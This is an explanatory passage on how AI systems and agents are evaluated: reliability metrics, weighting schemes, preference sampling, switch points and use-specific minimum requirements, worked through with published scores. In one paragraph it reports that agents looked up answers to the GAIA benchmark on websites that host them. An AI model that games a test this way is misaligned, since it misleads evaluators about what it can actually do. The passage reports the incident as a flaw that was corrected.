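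The predictability metrics compare the agent's stated confidence with what happened. Calibration is high if tasks given 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination is high if the agent is more confident about the tasks it gets right than about those it gets wrong. The Brier score reflects both. If cᵢ is the agent's confidence on task i, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then over T tasks

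P = 1 − (1/T) Σ(cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The overall score is the plain mean of three dimensions:

R = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability metrics so that an agent doesn't score higher just by getting more tasks right. The score therefore makes sense only alongside an accuracy figure. An agent that failed every task, and said each time that it had failed, would get full marks for outcome consistency and predictability. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, one agent completed only 27.6% of its tasks and scored 0.76 for reliability, while another completed 52.8% and scored 0.73.

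#### What the study tested and found

The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026 (a preprint covered 14). It tested each model on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated airline customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

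Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times under the same conditions. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with changed data formats, and with tools that failed 20% of the time. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules, so the safety scores depend on how accurately it judged.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely noticeable on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents handled broken tools well but rephrased requests less well. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, possibly because they have more ways of solving a task.

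Agents also became better calibrated, but their stated confidence didn't reliably distinguish their successes from their failures. On the Princeton tracker, the most accurate agent completes 80% of its tasks, but its discrimination score is 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A company that wanted to send only the doubtful cases to its staff would get little help from that agent's stated confidence.

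Having one public test has both helped and hurt the index. Its original formula for outcome consistency gave a zero to any task whose five runs didn't all agree, so four successes out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the group corrected it. Fewer people would probably have looked for such errors in a company's private test. But GAIA is so well known that some websites host its answers. The group found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to one of these sites, and has since blocked access to the common ones.

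#### Why safety is reported separately

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because the worst failures are rare, and an average hides them. In their example, an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Its safety score would be 0.99. If safety were a fourth dimension with equal weight, that 1% would lower the overall score by only 0.0025, which a slightly better response to reworded instructions would offset. They instead treat any worsening in safety as a hard constraint.

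The separation solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is also an average. The second-ranked agent on the tracker broke a rule in about 6% of its tasks, and the average severity of those violations was about half the maximum, yet its safety score is a near-perfect 0.97. A buyer can see this only by reading the two safety metrics separately. When they released the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues wrote that they were still revising how they measure safety.

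#### What the designers say about different uses

The index is close to one score for every use, but its designers don't recommend using it that way. They distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. A programmer reads a coding assistant's suggestion before accepting it, so an erratic suggestion is mostly a nuisance, but a refund issued by a customer-service agent takes effect at once. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable acting alone.

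For some uses, a high score on a metric can even be a bad sign. A brainstorming tool that offered the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be nearly useless. The study lets users reweight or drop dimensions, and its authors advise companies to build further tests around their own data and circumstances. They present the equal-weight score as a default for comparing agents and don't claim that it settles whether to deploy one.

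### How common context-free evaluation is

The figure most often used to show that evaluators neglect deployment context comes from *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, a review by Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025). They searched arXiv and Google Scholar for English-language work on evaluating AI agents published between January 2023 and April 2025. Of the 138 papers they screened, 84 met their criteria. They recorded whether each paper included at least one metric of a given kind.

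| Kind of metric | Share of the 84 papers |
|---|---|
| Technical, such as task success or speed | 83% |
| Safety and governance | 53% |
| Human-centred, such as trust or fit with the workflow | 30% |
| Economic | 30% |
| Both technical and human-centred | 15% |
| Any measurement of behaviour over time | 5% |

The review's 83% includes every paper that reported at least one technical metric, even if that metric was response time or computing cost. A study that spent months observing nurses and also reported one accuracy figure would count. This makes the figure easy to overread. For example, *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, restates it as the share of evaluations that "focus on technical correctness".

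The review also did not record whether a test was general or local. It counted accuracy on one hospital's own records as a technical metric, just as it did accuracy on a public benchmark. Its figures on standardisation are more informative. Formal benchmarks were referred to by 72% of the technical metrics, while only 18% of the human-centred ones used a validated instrument. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards whatever is easy to automate and repeat. A defender of general scores could reply that being easy to automate and repeat is what makes results comparable.

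The 5% is harder to explain away, since it amounts to about four papers. Almost none of this research could have shown whether an agent got worse after some months, or whether its users gradually stopped checking its work. However, the sample covers only papers published up to April 2025, and companies may run longer tests that they don't publish.

### Whether equal weights are neutral

The main objection to a general score is that equal weights are also a choice, and they may not suit any particular user. The reliability index gives each dimension a third of the total score. The Brier score is the only metric in the predictability dimension, so it counts for a third of the total. Robustness to reworded instructions counts for a ninth, and the order of actions counts for an eighteenth. The calibration, discrimination and safety metrics don't enter the total directly.

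The designers had to decide which parts of the score to weight equally. Princeton's *Methodology* explains that equal weights for every consistency metric would have given the two action metrics half the weight in that dimension, so the group averaged those two first. This is sensible, but someone who audits an agent's every step might have preferred equal weights for every metric.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes the objection beyond weights. In traditional software engineering, reliability is the chance that a system performs as required, which depends on what its users ask of it. Engineers describe the use with an operational profile, which gives the probability P(x) of each kind of request x. In the simplest case, if F(x) is 1 when the system fails on x and 0 when it doesn't,

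probability of failure = Σ P(x) F(x)

Suppose a system fails on 2% of routine requests and 20% of unusual ones. For a user whose requests are 95% routine, it fails 2.9% of the time. For a user with an even mix, it fails 11% of the time. A rival that fails on 5% of both kinds is worse for the first user and better for the second. A benchmark with an even mix would rank the rival higher and mislead the first user, even though every test result was correct.

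Benchmarks tend to make this worse by favouring hard cases, which reveal weaknesses but may seldom come up in practice. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth of the 0.2 prevented by fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

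Zhao's definition also conflicts with the one used in the agent index. An agent that fails every time and says so is highly predictable but, by Zhao's definition, completely unreliable. Two scores called "reliability" can therefore rank the same systems in opposite orders. A broader label doesn't avoid this problem. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes general-purpose reliability from reliability in one domain, but it makes both depend on how failure is defined and scored.

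Defenders can reply that a buyer needs a starting point and can adjust a neutral default later. Results from the Princeton agent tracker give this some support. Its top-ranked agent scores higher on all three dimensions than seven of the other fourteen, so a buyer looking for the most reliable agent could rule out those seven without choosing any weights.

The default weights matter more among the top-ranked agents. The first agent scores 0.87 overall and the second 0.86. If consistency gets 60% of the weight and the other two dimensions 20% each, the second agent moves ahead by 0.854 to 0.848, a gap small enough that rounding could change the order. Princeton publishes the dimension scores, so anyone can do this calculation, but a buyer who sees only the ranking accepts the default weights without choosing them.

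The same reply partly answers Zhao, who accepts that public benchmarks are valuable for comparing models. In the example above, both users could work out their own failure rates if the benchmark reported results for routine and unusual requests separately. Testers can also overrepresent difficult cases and correct for this afterwards, if they know how common those cases are in use. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a related compromise in which each industry extends a small common core of metrics.

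However, neither GAIA nor τ-bench tested agents with doctors, so a hospital could not reweight their scores to learn whether its doctors would catch an agent's mistakes.

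## The case for reweighting common dimensions for each use

Reweighting is a compromise between one general score and a separate evaluation for every use. All buyers rely on the same tests and dimensions but choose their own weights, so a hospital and a retailer could read the same published results and reasonably buy different systems.

Changing the weights takes minutes in a spreadsheet and needs no new tests. Buyers can still compare scores on each dimension, because a privacy score of 70 comes from the same test for every buyer.

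Evaluators have good reasons to vary their priorities by context. Stanton and Jensen cite Muir's view that the components of a machine's perceived trustworthiness differ in importance, and that their importance changes with context. Steinle describes how a merit can become a liability. Explanations may help a doctor check a diagnosis, but an attacker can use them to extract private information or copy the model, so explainability deserves less weight where attacks are likely. Weights capture only part of this, because these schemes have no negative weights. An evaluator can ignore explainability by giving it a weight of zero, but can't count it against a system.

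Recent tools let users set the weights. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten scores for an AI agent into a weighted sum from 0 to 100. Its default weights still need empirical calibration. To limit how much high scores can offset a very low one, it caps the total at 30 if the agent does very badly on security or either of two other scores. *HugSelect* (2026) helps people choose a foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers build applications on. In its worked example, the user gives 20% of the weight to file format and 15% to perceived reliability. Those weights would be strange for a hospital but may suit a hobbyist whose computer can run only one format.

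### ComplAI's weighted trust factor

*ComplAI* (De, Panchanan and colleagues, 2022) scores models that make predictions from tables of data, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. It scores them on explainability, robustness, performance, fairness and resistance to drift, which is a change in the data after training. Several of the scores depend on counterfactuals, which are altered cases that get a different prediction, such as the same loan applicant with an income of $40,000 instead of $35,000 and one more year of service. A model scores higher on explainability if few details have to change to reverse its prediction, and higher on robustness if the change has to be large.

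ComplAI then combines the chosen scores in a weighted sum, called the AI trust factor.

De and colleagues argue that the weights should depend on the use, and they leave the choice to experts in the relevant field. They contrast predicting disease with predicting churn, or which customers are about to leave. A disease model needs to be more explainable and fair, they say, while a churn model can be only reasonably explainable as long as it performs very well.

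They didn't test this contrast, because their experiments gave every dimension equal weight. But we can try it with the scores they published for four lung-cancer detectors. The table below uses two illustrative sets of weights. The "disease" weights give explainability and fairness 30% each and split the rest equally among the other dimensions. The "churn" weights give performance 60% and the other dimensions 10% each.

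| Model | Explainability | Robustness | Performance | Drift | Fairness | Equal weights | Disease weights | Churn weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.3 | 95.9 | 75.6 | 84.8 | 97.0 | 87.5 | **88.6** | 81.6 |
| Boosted decision trees | 74.7 | 89.8 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 99.0 | **88.1** | 87.7 | **87.7** |
| Support vector machine | 56.4 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 82.6 | 98.0 | 84.8 | 82.3 | 86.0 |
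| Small neural network | 81.4 | 73.6 | 82.1 | 95.9 | 99.0 | 86.4 | 87.6 | 84.2 |

The boosted trees rank first with equal weights and the churn weights, but logistic regression, the simplest of the four models, ranks first with the disease weights. The same test results therefore lead to different choices for different uses, which is what supporters of reweighting want.

The disease weights are open to dispute. Logistic regression has the lowest performance score of the four models, nearly 12 points below the boosted trees, and many patients would rather have a detector that is right more often than one that is easier to explain. Doctors who agree entirely about what happens in the clinic could still disagree about which dimension should count for more.

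De and colleagues also worked through a loan-approval model. Its precision was 88%, meaning that 88% of the applicants it approved should have been approved. But it did very poorly on applicants with no credit history and was especially unfair to unmarried women. The researchers decided that the model could not be deployed based on these separate findings rather than the weighted total, which might have hidden both problems.

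### NIST's withdrawn model of user trust

Stanton and Jensen's draft for NIST goes further than ComplAI because it includes the risk of the setting as well as the weights. It models perceived trustworthiness, so its numbers represent a user's judgement, not how trustworthy the system is. In the full model, trust is the product of the user's general readiness to trust AI, the experience of using the system, and the system's perceived technical trustworthiness, which is a weighted sum over nine characteristics.

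The user first rates how much each characteristic c matters in the setting, from 1 to 10. Dividing this rating, q, by the sum of all nine ratings gives the characteristic's pertinence, which is its weight:

p꜀ = q꜀ / Σq

The next step is to judge whether the system is good enough on each characteristic. Its sufficiency is its measured value, m, divided by the risk of the setting, r, which also runs from 1 to 10:

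s꜀ = m꜀ / r

Perceived technical trustworthiness is then

PTT = Σ p꜀s꜀

Stanton and Jensen rated the risk at 10 for the critical-care doctor and 2 for the student choosing songs. They also supplied all the other inputs but multiplied them only for the accuracy dimension. The rest of the calculation is in the table.

| Characteristic | Doctor's rating | Diagnostic tool's value | Contribution | Student's rating | Song recommender's value | Contribution |
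|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 0.012 | 9 | 90% | 0.092 |
| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 0.013 | 9 | 95% | 0.097 |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 0.012 | 9 | 85% | 0.087 |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 0.005 | 3 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 0.005 | 3 | 30% | 0.010 |
| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 0.012 | 2 | 2% | 0.000 |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 0.013 | 2 | 5% | 0.001 |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 0.000 | 2 | 0% | 0.000 |
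| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 0.002 | 5 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Total | 65 | | 0.074 | 44 | | 0.288 |

The song recommender scores almost four times as high as the diagnostic tool, although its measured values are no better on any characteristic and much worse on most.

#### What drives the gap

The same risk rating applies to all nine characteristics, so it can be taken outside the sum:

PTT = (1/r) × Σ p꜀m꜀

The sum on the right is an ordinary weighted mean, and it can be worked out for each system with either user's weights.

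| System | With the doctor's weights | With the student's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tool | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Song recommender | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Before the scores are divided by risk, the diagnostic tool leads by 0.74 to 0.58 when each user applies their own weights. It also leads when both systems are scored with the doctor's weights or both with the student's. Switching from the doctor's weights to the student's would raise the tool's score by 0.11, but only the risk ratings put the song recommender ahead. With the song recommender's risk rated 2, the diagnostic tool would score higher only if its own risk were rated below about 2.6.

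The division also limits how high a tool can score. A flawless diagnostic tool, with 100% on every characteristic, would score 0.1 in critical care, which a song recommender could match with 20% on everything. A low score might accurately describe how much a wary doctor would trust the tool, but a flawless tool deserves to be relied on however high the stakes, so the formula would be a poor measure of trustworthiness itself.

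The risk rating may not matter to a buyer. A hospital comparing two diagnostic tools for the same ward would divide both totals by 10, which leaves their order unchanged. Only the weights and measured values could affect which tool came first. The risk rating would matter if the hospital had a pass mark, but the draft doesn't provide one.

#### Compensation and a misprint

The diagnostic tool scores zero for accountability, which the doctor rates 10 out of 10 for importance. Its weighted mean is still 0.74, and perfect accountability would raise it only to 0.89, because accountability has 15% of the weight. Even if the doctor calls three characteristics essential, each gets only part of the total weight.

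The draft also contains arithmetic errors. Stanton and Jensen print the doctor's weight for accuracy as 0.12, but it should be 9/65, or 0.138. They print 0.07 for objectivity and security, which should be 3/65, or 0.046. The printed weights add up to 0.98, and using them would change the total only from 0.074 to 0.073.

Stanton and Jensen left open how to measure pertinence and how to rate risk. On its *AI User Trust* project page, NIST presents the equation as an illustration and hopes later research will show how precisely user trust can be measured. NIST continued that research with an online study of federal employees and members of the public, described on its *Human-Centered SI* page (SI is short for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses in place of AI under a September 2026 executive order). Participants imagined using AI in various settings and answered existing questionnaires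 about trust in automation. The results, published in 2025, mostly agreed with theory. They support using the questionnaires to measure trust, but they don't show how much weight an evaluator should give accuracy or privacy.

### Preference sampling

ComplAI and the NIST draft both need exact weights, which few people can supply with any confidence. Steinle's preference sampling uses a large number of different weights instead. The evaluator draws many sets of weights at random, works out every model's weighted sum for each set, and records which model comes first. A model's score is the share of draws that it wins:

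score of model A = draws in which A has the highest weighted sum / all draws

Steinle compares this to a hiring manager who consults a panel. Each panel member has different priorities and recommends one candidate, and the manager hires whoever gets the most recommendations.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. The evaluator controls it with one number per dimension, α₁ to αₙ. On average, dimension i gets a weight of

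αᵢ / (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ)

If every α is 1, all possible sets of weights are equally likely. For three dimensions, α values of 5, 3 and 3 give average weights of about 45%, 27% and 27%. Values of 50, 30 and 30 give the same averages, but individual draws stay much closer to them. An evaluator can therefore express both a preference and a degree of certainty about it.

#### What Steinle found

Steinle applied the method to published scores from TrustLLM and DecodingTrust. With every α set to 1, GPT-4 won about 45% of the draws on TrustLLM and Llama-2 won 56% on DecodingTrust. Steinle then emphasised robustness, privacy and fairness, both separately and together.

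| Emphasis | Winner on TrustLLM | Winner on DecodingTrust |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | GPT-4, 94.0% | GPT-4, 81.2% |
| Privacy | Llama-2, 87.7% | Llama-2, 91.5% |
| Fairness | Open Assistant, 74.0% | Llama-2, 94.1% |
| Robustness and privacy | GPT-4, 59.8% | Llama-2, 50.7% |
| Robustness and fairness | GPT-4, 65.6% | Llama-2, 66.7% |
| Privacy and fairness | Llama-2, 81.1% | Llama-2, 99.3% |
| All three | Llama-2, 52.7% | Llama-2, 89.9% |

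On both benchmarks, GPT-4 is the best choice for a buyer who cares most about robustness, and Llama-2 is the best choice for one who cares most about privacy. This is good evidence for reweighting, because the benchmarks use different tests. Their results differ on fairness, probably because the DecodingTrust comparison did not include Open Assistant.

In the DecodingTrust results, Steinle's table gives Llama-2 50.7% for robustness with privacy and 66.7% for robustness with fairness, but the text reverses the two figures. The paper doesn't give the α values for these rows, so readers can't recompute the figures. Llama-2 wins in both cases, but it is unclear which win was narrow.

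Steinle also tested the effect of growing confidence by raising the α for one dimension while keeping the others at 1. On TrustLLM, Llama-2 took first place from GPT-4 when the α for privacy rose from 1 to 2, and it won 99.3% of the draws when the α reached 10. But raising a single α also changes the preference. Privacy's average weight rose from 17% to 29% and then to 67%, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from confidence alone.

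#### Where counting wins misleads

Preference sampling gives a model no credit for coming second, however close it was. Baidu's ERNIE had the second-highest average of the 21 models on TrustLLM, at 75.1%, but preference sampling gave it 0.0%. Open Assistant ranked seventeenth, with an average of 40.9%, but got 9.8%. Steinle applied the method twice, first within each dimension and then across dimensions, which strengthened the effect. Open Assistant won about half the draws within fairness, so it came first overall whenever a draw gave fairness enough weight. Steinle acknowledges that the method may penalise models that often finish second.

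A model's share of wins also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Steinle suggests that GPT-4 may have done worse on DecodingTrust than on TrustLLM because GPT-3.5 took some of its wins, much as two similar candidates can split a vote.

A model can survive a Pareto comparison and still be unable to win under any weights. Vicuna is an example. Averaging the scores of Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 on each dimension gives results higher than Vicuna's on all eight, so at least one of those two models must have a higher weighted sum than Vicuna, whatever the weights. Steinle is therefore wrong to assume that every model that survives a Pareto comparison would win if enough draws of weights were made. Excluding Vicuna matters little, but a balanced model could be excluded in the same way even if a buyer wanted a system with no serious weakness.

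An older method avoids some of these problems. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) traces the use of a probability distribution over weights to work by Lahdelma and colleagues in 1998. As *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) explains, the older method calculates how likely each option is to take every rank, not just the first, so ERNIE's near misses would be visible. It also averages the sets of weights that put a given option first. A hospital could check whether that average resembles its own priorities, which is probably easier than choosing weights from scratch.

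### Whether arbitrary weights matter

Nobody can prove that privacy deserves 25% of a score and not 20%, so critics can fairly call any exact weights arbitrary. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), an analysis of the EU AI Act, says that weights depend on the context and the designer, and proposes that designers declare and justify them in a standard format that regulators can audit. That would make bad weights easier to challenge, but it wouldn't show buyers how precise the weights need to be.

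A switch-point calculation does. It finds the weights at which one model overtakes another, and it is the source of the 49% and 59% thresholds given earlier for robustness on the DecodingTrust scores. Let R be the total weight of the three robustness dimensions, divided equally among them, and let the other five dimensions share the rest equally. Each model's overall score is

S = R × (mean robustness score) + (1 − R) × (mean of the other five)

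| Model | Mean robustness score | Mean of the other five | Overall at R = 40% | Overall at R = 55% | Overall at R = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 60.7 | 83.1 | **74.2** | 70.8 | 67.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.5 | 73.6 | 72.4 | **71.9** | 71.5 |
| GPT-4 | 76.5 | 64.9 | 69.5 | 71.3 | **73.0** |

Suppose one model leads by a points on the other five dimensions and trails by b points on robustness. The two models tie when

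R = a / (a + b)

Llama-2 leads GPT-3.5 by 9.5 points on the five dimensions other than robustness and trails it by 9.8 on robustness, so the two tie when robustness gets about 49% of the weight (9.5/19.3). GPT-3.5 leads GPT-4 by 8.7 points on the same five dimensions and trails it by 6.0 on robustness, so they tie when robustness gets about 59%.

This answers much of the objection. A buyer who can't decide whether to weight robustness at 20% or 40% doesn't need to, because Llama-2 ranks first either way. The exact weight matters only near the point where the top-ranked model changes, and there the two leading models score almost the same, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference on these measures.

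The calculation can also find a safe choice for a buyer who is unsure of the exact weights. Suppose a company is sure only that robustness deserves between 40% and 70% of the weight. Within that range, Llama-2 could fall as far as 5.6 points behind the best model and GPT-4 as far as 4.6, but GPT-3.5 would never be more than 1.8 points behind. GPT-3.5 scores highest in only a third of the range, so counting wins would miss its main advantage.

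#### How fragile a switch point is

Small errors in the scores can move the switch points a long way. If Llama-2's overall score were one point too high, its true tie with GPT-3.5 would be at about 44%, not 49%. A one-point error in GPT-4's score would move its tie with GPT-3.5 by almost seven percentage points. The middle band, where GPT-3.5 wins, is only ten percentage points wide, so such errors could shrink or widen it considerably.

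The result also depends on dividing the weight equally within each group. The next table shows the effect of changing one dimension's weight at a time and splitting the rest equally among the other seven. Every dimension starts at 12.5%, and Llama-2 ranks first with those weights.

| Dimension whose weight changes | When Llama-2 loses first place | New leader |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Above 17% | GPT-3.5 |
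| Misleading examples | Above 20% | GPT-3.5 |
| Altered text | Above 37% | GPT-3.5, then GPT-4 above 39% |
| Unfamiliar input | Above 40% | GPT-4 |
| Toxicity | Below 6% | GPT-3.5 |
| Privacy | Below 5% | GPT-3.5 |
| Fairness | Below 3% | GPT-3.5 |
| Stereotype bias | Never | None |

Llama-2's lead is most sensitive to the weight on machine ethics, and raising that weight by less than five percentage points is enough to put another model first. A company that uses a model to sort internal records might care little about toxicity, and if it gave toxicity a weight below 6%, it would choose GPT-3.5. A buyer should therefore think hardest about the dimensions where a small change in weight would change which model ranks first.

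*HugSelect* includes a check of this kind with its recommendations. It changes the user's weights by 20% in either direction and reports whether the top choices change. Steinle's robustness-focused weights would fail this check. GPT-4 ranks first when robustness has a weight of 60%, but Llama-2 ranks first when that weight is cut by 20%, to 48%.

Several model rankings published in 2026 include similar checks, with mixed results.

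- In *LivingArena* (2026), models question one another and are scored on both asking and answering. GPT-5.5 came first at every weighting tested, from all the weight on answering to all of it on asking. But one of the DeepSeek models fell from second to fifth when asking got a quarter of the weight.
- *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) ranks models on how far they change their way of speaking when a prompt calls for it. The same four models stayed at the top under every scoring rule tested, but the order of the first three depended on the weights, so the paper names no winner.
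- *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests models that imitate people answering surveys. With only two of the five components counted, the order of the models had a correlation of just 0.50 with the default order. Yet two simple statistical methods fitted to the survey data beat every language model whatever the weights.

The weights may thus determine the ranking in some comparisons and barely affect it in others. An evaluator can check by recalculating the ranking with different weights, which requires no new tests if the separate scores are available. This check is less useful when someone has chosen the weights to favour a product, because that person can also choose which alternative weights to show.

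### What new weights cannot change

Reweighting can only rearrange information that the tests have produced. Suppose two systems get identical scores on all eight DecodingTrust dimensions, but one of them shows patients' records to the wrong staff when connected to a hospital's database. The systems will tie under any set of weights. A switch-point calculation would correctly show that the choice between them doesn't depend on the weights, but it wouldn't reveal the privacy failure.

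For one of the three tests in the DecodingTrust privacy score, for example, Wang and colleagues tried to make models reveal email addresses from a public archive of emails sent by employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. They averaged how often a model got the whole address right, how often it got the part before the @ sign, and how often it got the domain. If a hospital gave privacy 60% of the total weight, a fifth of its overall score would depend on those addresses, and none of it would depend on how the system handled the hospital's own records.

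The hospital could get a more relevant score by reweighting the tests within the dimension. It might drop the Enron test and keep the one that checks whether a model leaks personal details from earlier in a conversation, which is closer to what happens on a ward. This works only if the evaluators publish each test's results separately and at least one test resembles the hospital's work.

ComplAI has the same difficulty with explainability. Its score rewards a model if changing one or two details would reverse the prediction. In one of its examples, a 50-year-old would pay a high insurance premium if they were two years older and had a much higher body mass index. That explanation may be clear enough for a customer, but a doctor who wants to know why a model classified a scan as showing cancer might need to see which part of the scan led to that result. Giving explainability more weight in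 a hospital would favour models that score well under ComplAI's definition, whether or not their explanations helped doctors.

In its report on the ARIA pilot, NIST says it intends to explore weighting indicators. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), published for comment in August, goes beyond reweighting by giving organisations a four-stage method for building assessments around their own objectives, including the choice of tests.

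## The case for minimum requirements set by the use

A hospital that puts 60% of the weight on privacy can still end up buying a system that leaks patients' records, if the system scores well enough on everything else. To prevent this, supporters of minimum requirements argue that the use should determine how well a system must do on each dimension, and that a system that falls short on any one of them should fail regardless of its other scores.

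Translation is a simple example. The BLEU score measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one, from 0 to 100 (a perfect match). *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) cites a German standards roadmap that recommends a score of at least 35 for translating social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. A model that scores 40 is good enough for the posts but not for the letters, and better privacy protection wouldn't make it good enough for the letters.

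One argument for minimum requirements is that the people harmed by a failure often gain nothing from the strengths that are supposed to make up for it. If a system leaks a patient's records, its politeness and equal treatment of groups don't help that patient. Minimum requirements also let evaluators avoid the difficult question of how many points of accuracy a point of privacy is worth, though they must still decide what level is tolerable for the use.

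### The Fraunhofer catalogue

The guideline is better known by its subtitle, the *AI Assessment Catalog*. Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems published it in German in 2021 and in English in 2023. It guides developers and auditors in assessing a single machine-learning application on six dimensions: reliability, fairness, transparency, data protection, safety and security, and autonomy and control.

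The assessment starts with the developer describing what the application does, its inputs and outputs, the larger system it belongs to and how much people supervise it. The developer also names settings where nobody should use it.

The assessor then rates the protection requirement of each dimension as low, medium or high, according to the damage a failure there could cause. Poretschkin and colleagues give examples for each level.

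| Protection requirement | Fairness | Autonomy and control |
|---|---|---|
| High | Granting visas, lending money, choosing medical treatment | Driving passengers without a driver; changing carers' voices so that patients with dementia think they are talking to a relative |
| Medium | Recognising faces in social media photos, transcribing speech | Giving fitness advice, choosing a reader's news |
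| Low | Predicting machine failures, personalising advertisements | Identifying birds by their calls, planning a route |

The assessor sets aside any dimension rated low, which saves work and keeps attention on the serious risks. The assessor always examines reliability, because it can't be rated low. If wrong answers did no damage, the owner could replace the application with one that gave random answers.

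For each remaining dimension, the assessor works through a list of risk areas. For reliability, these include errors on ordinary inputs, errors on corrupted inputs, and a decline in performance over time. The assessor decides which risks matter for this application and sets an objective for each area. They then choose criteria, with a metric and a target range where possible, and justify them in writing. The catalogue contains no universal thresholds, because a level that suits one application would be too lenient or too strict for another. A program that suggests how to finish a handwritten word can make mistakes that would be unacceptable in one that checks signatures on contracts.

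The developer next provides evidence that the application meets the criteria. The evidence can come from the training data, the model, the software around the model, or the way people run the application. It includes test results, documents and procedures, such as a way for affected people to complain and a named body that must deal with complaints.

Finally, the assessor judges the remaining risk on each dimension as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. The assessor can't call the application trustworthy if any risk is unacceptable, and does so if all are negligible. If some risks are non-negligible but acceptable, the assessor may still call it trustworthy, but only if reducing those risks would make another dimension worse. For example, a lender might accept a less accurate model of creditworthiness because experts can't interpret the most accurate one. The catalogue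 therefore allows some compensation between dimensions, but the assessor has to justify it case by case, and it can't offset an unacceptable risk.

#### One translation model in two applications

Suppose that a social network and a hospital use the same translation model, which has a BLEU score of 40 on both kinds of text. The network translates public posts for its readers, and the hospital translates letters from foreign clinics for its doctors. An assessor might rate the two applications like this:

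| Dimension | Social media posts | Medical letters |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Medium | High |
| Autonomy and control | Low | Medium |
| Transparency | Low | Medium |
| Reliability | Medium | High |
| Safety and security | Low | High |
| Data protection | Low | High |

For the posts, the assessor examines only fairness and reliability. The model passes on reliability because its average score of 40 is above the recommended minimum of 35. For fairness, the assessor might require a score of at least 35 in every language the network offers, so the model would fail if it scored 28 in one of them, even with an average of 40.

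The medical letters need an assessment on all six dimensions, and the model misses the recommended 45. The application could still pass, because the catalogue's verdict covers the whole application. The hospital could have a qualified translator check every diagnosis and dose before the doctor sees the letter, which might reduce the remaining risk enough without any change to the model. If the hospital can't do this and the assessor finds the risk unacceptable, excellent data protection can't make up for it.

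The hospital might be able to justify using a weaker model if the remaining risk is not negligible but still acceptable. For example, a better model might run only on another company's servers, so using it would mean sending patients' letters outside the hospital. The hospital could then argue that it accepts weaker translations to protect patients' data. It could not simply argue that the better model costs too much, because cost is not one of the six dimensions.

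### Approval for stated conditions

A verdict of this kind holds only for the conditions the assessor considered. Automated-driving engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. For a particular vehicle, they might be motorways, daylight, dry weather and speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour. Approval covers only those conditions, and outside them the vehicle has to hand control to a person or stop safely. Confiance.ai's weld-inspection tests relied on the same idea.

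*Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) extends the concept from vehicles to all AI systems that the EU treats as high-risk. Its framework pairs the domain with behaviour competencies, which are the things a system must be able to do within that domain. Developers use both throughout the system's life to estimate the remaining risks. They write restrictions on use, look for cases in which the system malfunctions, choose test scenarios and metrics, and build an argument that the system is trustworthy under those restrictions. They also have to consider the people who work with the system.

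For the hospital's translation tool, the domain might be typed cardiology letters in Polish or Turkish. The competencies could include getting drug names, doses and negations right, and passing a letter to a human translator if part of the scan is missing. The developers would then test the tool on such letters, including badly scanned ones.

The framework requires a system to meet all seven of the EU expert group's requirements. Stettinger and colleagues call the requirements equally important in this sense, not in the sense that each gets the same weight. They wrote while the EU AI Act was still a draft, and the final law's requirements for high-risk systems, in Articles 9 to 15, differ somewhat from the seven. For example, they don't include a separate requirement on societal and environmental well-being.

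Stated conditions also give developers an easy way to pass. If the translation tool does badly on handwritten letters, its developer can exclude them from the domain, and the score might rise from 40 to 46 without improving the model. The exclusion is reasonable if the hospital keeps handwritten letters out of the tool, but if busy staff scan them anyway, they will be using it in conditions that nobody approved.

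### The EU AI Act

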